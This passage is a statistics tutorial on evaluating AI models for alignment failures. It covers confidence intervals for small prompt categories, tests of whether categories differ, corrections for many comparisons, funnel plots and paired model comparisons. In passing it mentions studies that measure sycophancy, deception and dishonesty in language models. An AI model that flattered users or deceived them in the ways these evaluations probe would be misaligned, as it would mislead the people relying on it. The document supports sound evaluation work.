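Alignment evaluations look for behaviour such as deception or flattery, often in long simulated conversations, and can have all of these problems at once. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, plays them out with the model under test and grades the transcripts from 1 to 10. They tested 16 models for four behaviours. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations and reported the share that scored at least 7, with the standard deviation across suites.

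Repeating the whole process is better than rerunning fixed prompts, because new scenarios can reveal data noise as well as prediction noise. But three suites are too few to measure the spread reliably. If suite scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from three of them has a 22% chance of being less than half the true value, so some error bars will be short only by chance. The spread also doesn't reflect variation from anything the suites share, including the model that plays the simulated user. Changing that model shifted some results substantially. With GPT-5 in the role, one implanted trait raised the average score by about one point, compared with about six points with other models in the role.

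Gupta and colleagues also ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores varied little in scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and most in those with middling averages, as the formula pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) predicts. To check the grading, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the grader they chose, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels. That is good agreement on the order of the transcripts, but 40 is too few to establish a false-alarm rate near 1%.

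In a five-day project in 2026, a small team tested 14 models for dishonesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using 26 kinds of rewording. To run each original prompt 20 times and each rewording four times, the team limited each test to two or three original prompts. A single model's responses to the same condition often varied widely, and most effects of rewording did not carry over to other models or tests. The clearest exception was that hypothetical framing made models more sycophantic.

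The team acknowledged that having so few prompts limited what they could conclude. If half the variance lay between prompts, running two prompts 20 times each would give about as precise an estimate as running four independent prompts once each. The same 40 runs could have covered 40 different prompts.

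## How much one small category can tell

An evaluator who sees three failures in 25 prompts needs to know which underlying failure rates could plausibly have produced them. Statisticians usually give a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the underlying rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The most common formula is unreliable when failures are rare. Better formulas still give a wide range for a category of 25 prompts, and a perfect score is weaker evidence than a spike in failures.

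### Why the usual interval fails

The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, written p̂:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. It also relies on the observed rate being close enough to the underlying rate to replace it in the standard error.

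Neither holds when there are few failures. Three failures in 25 prompts give an interval from −0.7% to 24.7%, which includes negative rates, which are impossible. Zero failures give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 25 passes proved that the model never fails. One, two or three failures put the lower limit below zero in any category of at least 14 prompts, even one with 2,500.

*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the same faults in real results. On a test of 20 tasks, in which models spelled out strings of letters using a separate software tool for each letter, some of the usual intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

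In the invented example, the usual interval misses the true rate of 2% in all 24 categories with no failures and contains it in the other 16. The interval is meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time, but it does so in 40% of these categories, which is also the long-run figure for categories of this kind.

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula. A computer draws 25 results at random from the 25 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates the failure rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. If all 25 prompts passed, every redraw contains 25 passes, and the interval again has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes fixing this by adding one made-up pass and one made-up failure to the results before redrawing. The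 interval for 25 passes out of 25 then runs from 0% to about 11%.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes the standard error. For each possible underlying rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself would produce, and it includes p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two rates at the edge gives, with z = 1.96:

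(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the Wilson interval is roughly the failure rate after adding two failures and two passes to the data, so a perfect score does not produce an interval of zero width. The method assumes that the items are independent and that the number of failures roughly follows a bell curve.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids the approximation by using the exact probability of each count. If k is the number of failures, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Both limits are points on a beta distribution, where B(q; a, b) is the value with a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution below it:

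lower limit = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

With no failures, the lower limit is zero. Clopper-Pearson assumes only that the items are independent and come from a category with one underlying rate. It guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate. The share is often higher because the number of failures must be a whole number, so the intervals tend to be wide.

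The third method is Bayesian. The evaluator first chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seem plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution after k failures in n prompts is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, the underlying rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is what many people wrongly believe about a confidence interval. However, a uniform prior is an odd choice for a safety test, because it gives a failure rate above 50% the same chance as one below. Evaluators can choose a more realistic prior using results from other categories, which the section on borrowing information covers.

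| Failures in 25 prompts | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13.3% | 0% to 13.7% | 0.1% to 13.2% |
| 1 | −3.7% to 11.7% | 0.7% to 19.5% | 0.1% to 20.4% | 0.9% to 19.6% |
| 2 | −2.6% to 18.6% | 2.2% to 25.0% | 1.0% to 26.0% | 2.4% to 25.1% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 24.7% | 4.2% to 30.0% | 2.5% to 31.2% | 4.4% to 30.2% |
| Coverage if the underlying rate is 2% | 40% | 91% | 99% | 91% |

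The three better methods give nearly the same interval. After three failures in 25 prompts, the underlying rate could be 4% or 30%, so the category may be only a little worse than the rest of the test or may fail almost a third of the time. With four times as much data and 12 failures in 100 prompts, the Wilson interval would narrow only moderately, to between 7% and 20%.

The last row shows that the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time when the rate is this low. Both exclude 2% whenever a category has two or more failures, which happens in 9% of cases. In the invented example, they miss the true rate in four of the 40 categories, all of them spikes, while Clopper-Pearson misses it only in the tallest spike. Even that Clopper-Pearson interval is misleading, because the 95% applies to a category chosen in advance, and the evaluator chose this one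 because it was the worst of 40.

If the prompts are related, all these intervals are too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests a correction that replaces n with the effective sample size and reduces it further when there are few families of prompts. Suppose the 25 prompts with three failures came from five templates, and results within each template had a correlation of 0.5. Using the effective sample size would widen the Wilson interval to between 2% and 46%, and the further reduction would widen it to between 1% and 59%.

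### Tests of the interval methods

To test an interval method, researchers choose an underlying rate, simulate many evaluations and count how many of the resulting intervals contain that rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 success rates at random from between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

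Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small tests, the usual interval and the bootstrap contained the true value much less often than their stated levels. They present their results as curves, but the average coverage of the usual 95% interval in their design can be calculated exactly, and it is about 50% with three questions and 77% with ten. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size, Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary, and all the methods came close by 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval.

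The design favors the Bayesian interval because the simulated success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is exactly right. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals were then often too wide on small tests. They tried fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95% as well, but none of these covers failure rates below 5%, which are common in safety categories. At a 2% failure rate, the uniform prior can also give too little coverage, as the table shows.

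*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* also tests only a limited range, with success rates from 50% to 95% and samples of 10 to 250. At the higher success rates, the usual interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time in samples below 50, and sometimes 60% of the time or less. Its coverage also rose and fell as the sample grew, so a slightly larger test could have a less reliable interval. Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the repaired bootstrap all did much better.

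A later and broader test largely supports Bowyer and colleagues' advice about single scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations, drew small samples from real benchmark results, and found that the Wilson interval was the best default for a single model's pass rate. But the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models on the same questions did worse than an older formula by Bonett and Price, both in worst-case coverage and in controlling false alarms. Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Some evaluation software already uses Wilson intervals. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), for example, uses them for proportions because they behave better near 0% and 100%.

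Engineers at Indeed reached the opposite conclusion about the bootstrap and strongly recommend it as a general method. In their simulations with one answer per question, its 95% intervals covered the true accuracy 95% to 96% of the time. But they tested it with 100 to 400 questions and a model that was right 70% of the time, so a typical simulated test had at least 30 wrong answers. The bootstrap's worst fault is that it gives an interval of zero width when no answers are wrong, which almost never happens under those conditions.

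The disagreement mostly disappears if the threshold is based on the expected number of failures, or of passes if those are rarer. In a category of 250 prompts with a 0.2% failure rate, the bootstrap interval has zero width 61% of the time, even though 250 is far above Arawjo's threshold of 100 items. Even with 1,000 prompts at that rate, the usual interval contains the true rate only about 86% of the time. The limit in the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, "a few hundred datapoints", is therefore too low for rare failures.

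The same objection applies to minimum sizes. Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out the categories of ten in SORRY-Bench. A category of 25 prompts would meet that minimum even if its expected number of failures were only 0.5. For such categories, the Wilson interval is a sensible default, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is safer when someone will rely on the stated confidence level, as in a claim that a model meets a safety limit.

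### What a perfect score can show

After a perfect score, only the upper limit is of interest, so an evaluator can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The one-sided 95% upper bound u is the rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% probability:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

For 25 prompts, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. This is lower than the table's 13.7% because the table uses a two-sided interval, with only 2.5% on each side.

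A well-known shortcut follows from taking logarithms:

n × ln(1 − u) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When u is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, which leaves

u ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It gives 12% for 25 prompts, and it is always slightly too high, which makes it a cautious estimate.

| Prompts, none failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a perfect score at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
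| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 82% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 13% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.2% |

A model that refused all ten requests in a SORRY-Bench category could still comply with a quarter of such requests. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

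Now suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model's failure rate in one category is below its usual 2%. The best possible result is no failures. At a 2% rate, the probability of no failures in n prompts is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 149 prompts. In a smaller category, even zero failures would not be surprising enough to suggest that the model does better there than elsewhere.

Even a small category can provide strong evidence that something is wrong if it has several failures. At a 2% failure rate, five failures in 25 prompts would have a probability of about one in 10,000. Three failures are about 19 times as likely at a 10% rate as at 2%. A perfect score is much weaker evidence, because a model that never fails is only 1.7 times as likely to get one as a model that fails 2% of the time.

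The asymmetry comes from the low failure rate. If a model usually failed 20% of prompts, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt in a category of only 14. As models improve and fail less often, evaluators need larger categories to tell whether a model does unusually well in one.

Pooling only the perfect categories makes the failure rate look too low. In the invented example, the 24 categories without failures contain 600 prompts, and the rule of three would put their failure rate below 0.5%, although the true rate is 2%. The calculation fails because the evaluator chose those categories for having no failures. If she pools all 40 categories, the Wilson interval for 21 failures in 1,000 prompts runs from 1.4% to 3.2%, which contains the true rate.

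### Sorting categories by an interval's limit

Ranking categories by one limit of their intervals partly sorts them by size, because the width of an interval depends heavily on the number of prompts. Keeping only the categories whose limit passes a threshold has the same problem, although both methods can seem more careful than using the observed rates. The following three categories have the same observed failure rate.

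| Failures | Observed rate | Wilson lower limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.8% | 40.4% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 5.5% | 17.4% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% | 12.0% |

The largest category ranks worst by the lower limit, and the smallest ranks worst by the upper limit. An evaluator who investigates only categories whose lower limit is above 5% will skip the smallest one. Ranking by the upper limit can even make a category with no failures look worse than one with several, because the upper limit is 28% for no failures in ten prompts but 11% for five failures in 100.

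In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. For each pairing of a model with an evaluation, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across different conditions. Noise in the measured rates limits that correlation even for a perfect predictor, so they estimated the highest correlation each pairing allowed and dropped the pairings where it was too low for a fair test.

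Blandfort and Pawar first applied the threshold to the lower limit of the confidence interval around this estimate. Pairings with few conditions had wide intervals, so the rule dropped some of them even when the estimate itself was high, "silently acting as a condition-count filter" in their words. Blandfort and Pawar then applied the threshold to the estimate itself and required at least three usable conditions. The new rule excluded six pairings as too noisy. Five of them came from the evaluation with the most conditions (33), so the rule was no longer just removing pairings with few conditions.

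Their remedy does not carry over directly to failure rates. When small categories are ranked by observed rate, the smallest ones again crowd both ends of the list. The lower limit is still useful for finding categories with strong evidence of a high failure rate, as long as nobody treats the others as safe. Evaluators who need to exclude small categories can state a minimum number of prompts and list the categories they left out.

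## Testing whether the categories differ at all

In the invented example, even the cautious Clopper-Pearson interval for the worst category excludes the true failure rate of 2%. An interval excludes that rate when its category has three or more failures, and there was a 41% chance that at least one of the 40 categories would. The evaluator picked the category with the most failures, so if any of the 40 intervals is wrong, the interval for that category is wrong too.

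She could instead compute simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all 40 are likely to contain their true failure rates. If she divides the 5% risk of error equally among the categories, each gets 0.125%, and the interval for three failures in 25 prompts widens to between 0.7% and 44%. That interval contains 2%, but it is too wide to be much use. It would be better to start by testing whether the 40 scores vary more than they would by chance.

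### The chi-square test

A homogeneity test measures how surprising the results would be if all the categories shared one underlying rate. The standard version is Karl Pearson's chi-square test, from 1900. The evaluator first calculates the overall failure rate p̂, which is 21/1,000 or 2.1%, and the expected number of failures in each category, 25 × 0.021 = 0.525. She then compares each category's count k with the expected count:

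X² = sum over categories of (k − np̂)² / (np̂(1 − p̂))

The denominator is the variance of a category's count, here 0.514, so a category that varies only by chance contributes about 1 on average.

| Failures in the category | Contribution of each | Number of categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 24 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.23 | 3 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 11.92 | 1 | 11.9 |
| All categories | | 40 | 42.8 |

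If the categories are equal, the total should average about 39 rather than 40, because the evaluator estimated the overall rate from the same results, which uses up one of the 40 "degrees of freedom". According to a standard chi-square table, a total of 42.8 or more would then occur about 31% of the time, so chance alone would often produce scores this uneven.

The chi-square table relies on the bell curve, which fits poorly when the expected count is half a failure. *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) examines the usual safeguard, which the statistician William Cochran proposed in the 1950s. Under this rule, the table can be used only if every expected count is at least 1 and at least 80% of them are 5 or more. The example fails this test because its 40 expected counts of failures are all 0.525. The paper illustrates the risk with a case of 12 patients and three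 treatment options. The table gives a p-value of 0.0498, just under the usual limit of 0.05, while an exact calculation gives 0.12.

Other evidence suggests that the rule is stricter than necessary. In *Type I error rate of the chi-square test of independence*, Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (1979) ran sampling experiments with small expected counts and found that the actual false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test rarely exceeded 6% in realistic cases. But their largest table was four by four, so the result may not extend to 40 categories with hardly any failures.

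### Shuffling the category labels

A computer can replace the chi-square table with a shuffle test, also called a permutation test, which needs no bell curve:

1. List all 1,000 prompts with their results and category labels.
2. Calculate a measure of unevenness, such as the chi-square total or the number of failures in the worst category.
3. Shuffle the labels at random, so that each category again gets 25 prompts but the 21 failures can land anywhere.
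4. Calculate the same measure for the shuffled results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, and count the shuffles that are at least as uneven as the real results.

If b out of m shuffles are at least as uneven, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(m + 1)

The added 1s count the real arrangement, which chance could also have produced. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that genetics software often leaves out the 1s and reports b/m, which can be exactly zero. If researchers tested 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no later correction could remove them.

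The invented example is small enough to work out what the shuffles would show in the long run. About 37% of them would have a chi-square total of at least 42.8, compared with the table's 31%. Here the table's error makes no difference, though an error of that size could matter for a result near 5%. About 45% of shuffles would have a category with three or more failures. (This is slightly higher than 41% because the test happened to produce 21 failures instead of the expected 20.)

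When all the categories are the same size, the chi-square total depends only on how many pairs of failures share a category. Twenty-one failures make 210 pairs, and each pair has a 24 in 999 chance of landing in the same category, so chance produces about five shared pairs on average. The real results have six: one in each of the three categories with two failures, and three in the category with three failures. The shuffle test would need ten shared pairs to give a p-value below 5%.

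When categories differ in size, the highest rate is a poor measure of the worst result, because it nearly always comes from one of the smallest categories. The evaluator can instead calculate a p-value for each category and compare the lowest p-value with the lowest from each shuffle.

The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. If they came from templates, failures on related prompts would cluster within categories, but shuffling would scatter them. The real results could then look more uneven than the shuffled ones even if the categories didn't differ. Shuffling whole templates instead of single prompts avoids this.

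### Corrections for many comparisons

A homogeneity test produces a single result for the whole chart, but evaluators often want to know which categories to flag. Testing each category separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm, a problem known as multiplicity. The usual corrections compare each category's p-value with a limit stricter than 5%.

| Method | Rule for 40 categories | What it keeps to 5% |
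|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value up to 0.05/40 | The chance of even one false alarm |
| Holm | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large | The chance of even one false alarm |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/40, and flag the k smallest | The average share of false alarms among flagged categories |

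The familywise error rate is the chance of even one false alarm, and the false discovery rate is the average share of flagged categories that are false alarms. Bonferroni's method works because the chance that at least one of 40 events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Holm's method gives the same protection and never flags fewer categories than Bonferroni's.

In the example, Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. If the evaluator tests each category against a 2% failure rate, three failures in 25 prompts have a p-value of 0.013, four have 0.0014 and five have 0.0001. The p-value for four failures is just above the limit, so a category needs five (an observed rate of 20%) before she can flag it. The worst category has three failures, and none of the methods flags it.

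Requiring five failures is stricter than the Bonferroni correction's 5% target. The chance that any of 40 equal categories reaches five is only about 0.5%, because failures come in whole numbers and no threshold lies between four and five. Zhu and Guo (2017) note in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* that methods designed for continuous measurements are often too strict for counts.

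The three methods differ once there are more failures. If one category had five failures and another had four, Bonferroni and Holm would flag only the first. Holm would flag a category with four failures only after flagging six others. Benjamini-Hochberg would flag both categories, because the second-smallest p-value only has to be below 2 × 0.05/40, or 0.0025. It would also flag categories with three failures if at least 11 categories had three or more. Chance alone would produce an average of about half a category with three or more failures, so about 5% of the 11 would be false alarms.

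Without a correction, many of the differences that a rating system flags can be due to chance. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes the American system HealthGrades, which gave one star to hospitals that were significantly worse than expected and five stars to those that were significantly better. If all hospitals were equal, its limits would have put 5% of them in each group. In practice, each group contained 10% to 15%, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues conclude that between a third and a half of the hospitals singled out were probably false positives.

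The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee can fail when the tests are related in certain ways. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli method keeps its guarantee however the tests are related, and *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) adapts that method to counts.

### Categories that could never be significant

Some categories are so small that no result could reach significance. In 1990, the statistician Robert Tarone pointed out that such categories can't cause false alarms either, so there is no reason to count them in the correction.

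This matters most when evaluators look for unusually safe categories. Suppose a test has 30 categories of 25 prompts and 10 categories of 300, and the evaluator wants to find the categories with failure rates below 2%. A perfect score has a p-value of 0.60 in a small category and 0.0023 in a large one. The Bonferroni threshold for 40 categories is 0.00125, so she couldn't flag even a large category with a perfect score.

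Tarone's method divides 0.05 by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. At each step, it counts the categories whose smallest possible p-value is within the resulting limit, and it stops when that count is no larger than the divisor. Here, the ten large categories can meet every limit down to 0.05/10 and the small ones can meet none, so the method stops at ten. The limit becomes 0.005, and a perfect score in a large category is now significant.

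The method excludes categories without using their results, so evaluators could do this screening before collecting any data, as *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out. The screening rarely helps when searching for unusually bad categories, because two failures out of two already have a p-value of 0.0004 at a 2% failure rate. With 40 categories, it would exclude only those with a single prompt.

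Another flaw in Tarone's method is that it may flag a category at a strict level but not at a looser one. This is because accepting a higher overall risk of false alarms can bring more categories into the count, which may tighten the limit for each one. Zhu and Guo avoid this by using all the p-values each category could produce, not just the smallest. For each observed p-value, they add up every category's probability of producing one at least that small by chance, and flag the category if the sum is at most 5%. They prove that this flags every category Tarone's method would, and sometimes more.

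### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows both the spread of the scores and the size of each category. According to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed it as an alternative to hospital league tables. An evaluator would plot each category's failure rate against its number of prompts and draw a horizontal line at a benchmark rate t, such as the overall rate. She would then add curves above and below the line at

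t ± z × √(t(1 − t)/n)

If the categories don't differ, about 95% of them should fall between the curves with z = 2, and about 99.8% with z = 3. The curves move closer together as categories get larger. When failures are rare, exact probabilities are better than this formula. The table shows the upper limits for a benchmark of 2%.

| Prompts in the category | Above the 95% limits | Above the 99.8% limits |
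|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 failures (20%) | 3 failures (30%) |
| 25 | 3 failures (12%) | 5 failures (20%) |
| 100 | 6 failures (6%) | 8 failures (8%) |
| 1,000 | 30 failures (3%) | 36 failures (3.6%) |

On a funnel plot of the invented example, the worst category would lie just above the upper 95% limit and well inside the 99.8% limits. No category could fall below the funnel, because even a perfect score is within the normal variation for 25 prompts. Evaluators can draw the limits before they see the results, but the limits don't correct for comparing several categories.

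Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, between two years at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts lay outside the 95% limits, where 8.4 were expected by chance, and three lay outside the 99.8% limits, where fewer than one was expected. Some of the differences were probably real, but about half of the 16 could be due to chance.

Statisticians call scores overdispersed when they vary more than chance would explain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues measure overdispersion by dividing the chi-square total by the number of units. A value near 1 means chance alone could explain the spread, and the invented example gives 1.07. They list four possible causes of a high value. The units may be so large that trivial differences become statistically significant, the units may follow different policies, the comparison may not adjust for differences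 between their patients, or some units may really perform worse.

All four have counterparts in AI evaluation. A developer may allow legal advice on purpose, and one category's prompts may be more provocative than another's. Related prompts and a grader that misreads one topic can also create extra spread. A significant homogeneity test therefore rules out chance under its assumptions, but it doesn't show which categories are weak or why they differ.

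If some variation is unavoidable, analysts can widen the funnel. They estimate the variance of the true rates between units, τ², and add it to the sampling variance:

t ± z × √(t(1 − t)/n + τ²)

After a correction for overdispersion, a unit stands out only if it is unusual compared with the normal variation among units. The correction can change the result for many hospitals. In an audit of 41 institutions, *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* identifies several outliers with the ordinary limits but only two after the correction, one of them better than expected.

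Wider limits can also hide real problems. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found that systematic differences may remain among units inside the widened limits. Similarly, if uneven safety training caused a model's scores to vary widely across all its categories, widening the limits would make that variation look normal.

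### Corrected comparisons in AI evaluation

The paper on *evalci*, a Python library for evaluation statistics, applies Holm's method to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. The nine models make 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

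The ordinary formula for comparing two proportions gives p-values between 0.017 and 0.029 for these three gaps, so each would have been significant on its own. After correction, all three have a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Question-level results were not public, so the paper reconstructed them from the overall scores and treated the models as if they had answered different questions. Comparing answers to the same questions would probably be more sensitive, so the paper acknowledges that three is an upper limit on the number of gaps that miss significance.

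Correcting for all 36 comparisons also made little difference. Holm's method relaxes its limit each time a comparison passes, and all the others had passed by the time it reached these three. Correcting for only the eight gaps between neighbouring categories would have produced the same three exceptions.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) also used simultaneous intervals, in this case for categories of prompts. It compared four image generators on Gecko, a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts sorted by skill. It combined a tenth of the available human ratings with many automated ones, and computed intervals with roughly 95% coverage across all the models and categories together. These intervals could still tell some models apart. Two of the generators, Imagen and SDXL, were level on prompts that test compositional language, but Imagen was significantly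 worse in a category called "Additive". The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the method treats everything estimated from the automated ratings as exact.

### What corrections can hide

The main objection to these corrections is that they hide real failures. In a category of 25 prompts, an uncorrected test at the 5% level requires three failures to flag the category, while a Bonferroni correction for 40 categories requires five. The next table shows how often a weak category of that size would be flagged under each threshold.

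| Underlying failure rate | Flagged at 3 failures | Flagged at 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 46% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 58% |
| 30% | 99% | 91% |

With Bonferroni's correction, she would miss nine out of ten categories in which the model fails five times as often as usual. The correction is a bad choice if a missed failure could hurt someone and checking a false alarm takes an afternoon of reading transcripts.

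The objection is right about the drawback, but the drawback is only damaging if people treat an unflagged category as safe. A non-significant test means the data are compatible with equal rates, but they may also be compatible with very unequal ones. Suppose half of the 40 categories had a 1% failure rate and the other half had 3%. With 21 failures, the expected number of pairs sharing a category would rise only from five to about six, which is the number in the example. The homogeneity test can hardly distinguish this threefold difference from no difference.

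Maia Polo and colleagues overlook this when they compare two chatbots on individual prompts. They estimate that Llama 3.3 70B is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts and tied on another 24%, and conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on all of these with no loss in performance. But they count a tie whenever the interval for the difference includes zero. Poorer data would widen the intervals and produce more ties, making the models look more interchangeable.

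How strict a correction should be depends on what happens to a flagged category. An evaluator needs a low risk of false alarms before publishing a claim that the model has a particular weakness, but not when choosing which transcripts to read first. In that case, the evaluator can start with the worst scores. Kroonenberg and Verbeek make a similar point about a patient choosing between two operations. If the operations are equally good, picking the one with the better record does no harm, so it would be worse for the patient to overlook a real difference than to imagine one.

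Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how England's healthcare regulator inspected the tenth of hospital trusts with the most statistical warning signs, plus a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the trusts' claims to meet a standard that they checked in the high-risk group, and 13% in the random group. The warning signs were useful, but the random inspections still found many problems that the statistics had missed.

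Evaluators can guard against chance spikes in ways other than correction. If they name a single category before the test, they don't have to correct for the other 39. They can also apply shrinkage before comparing categories, which pulls noisy scores towards the average.

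## Comparing two models category by category

Developers who release a new model usually want to know whether it is worse than the old one in any category. Noise in both models' scores adds to the noise in the difference between them. Running both models on the same prompts cancels some of this noise, but what remains can still hide a large decline in a small category. Outsiders have even more difficulty judging a decline when the developer publishes only the scores, as in OpenAI's system cards.

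### Counting disagreements

Suppose an evaluator runs an old and a new model on the same 25 prompts. The old model fails two (8%) and the new one fails eight (32%). Prompts that both models pass or both fail don't show which model is better, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts on which they disagree. Let b be the number of prompts that only the new model fails, and c the number that only the old model fails. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to count toward b or c.

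If the new model failed the same two prompts as the old one plus six others, then b = 6 and c = 0. The chance that six tosses all land on the same side is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

If the two models failed entirely different prompts, then b = 8 and c = 2. Ten tosses can give two, one or no heads in 45, 10 and 1 ways, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 0.109

| Prompts both models failed | Only the new model failed (b) | Only the old model failed (c) | p-value |
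|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

The scores are 8% and 32% in every row, but the difference is significant at the 5% level only in the first. A reader can't carry out the test from the scores alone, so the developer would have to publish b and c as well.

If the models answered different prompts, the evaluator can use Fisher's exact test. It gives a probability of 0.074 that ten failures, scattered at random over 50 responses, would split between the models at least as unevenly as 8 to 2. The test doesn't account for prompts that both models failed, so the probability it gives is usually too high when the models answered the same prompts.

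Five disagreements in the same direction have a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so a category can't show a significant difference unless the models disagree on at least six prompts. If the old model passed all 25 prompts in a category, the new one would have to fail six of them, or 24%. Two models that each fail about 2% of prompts will almost never disagree that often in a category of this size.

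Many programs approximate the exact calculation by comparing (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-square table. When all six disagreements favor the same model, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.014, less than half the exact value, so small categories need the exact calculation. Prediction noise also creates disagreements, even between two runs of the same model.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

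The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Evaluators often aim for 80%. If the models answer separate sets of prompts and have underlying failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts each model needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. To tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%, each model needs

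7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 prompts

For two models on the same prompts, the evaluator can score each prompt 1 if only the new model failed, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in failure rates, δ. Their variance is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, minus δ². The number of shared prompts needed is

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

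Pairing helps most when the new model fails on every item the old model failed on, plus some others. The table compares this best case with the unpaired requirement, starting from a failure rate of 2%.

| New model's failure rate | Prompts per model, unpaired | Shared prompts, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 780 |
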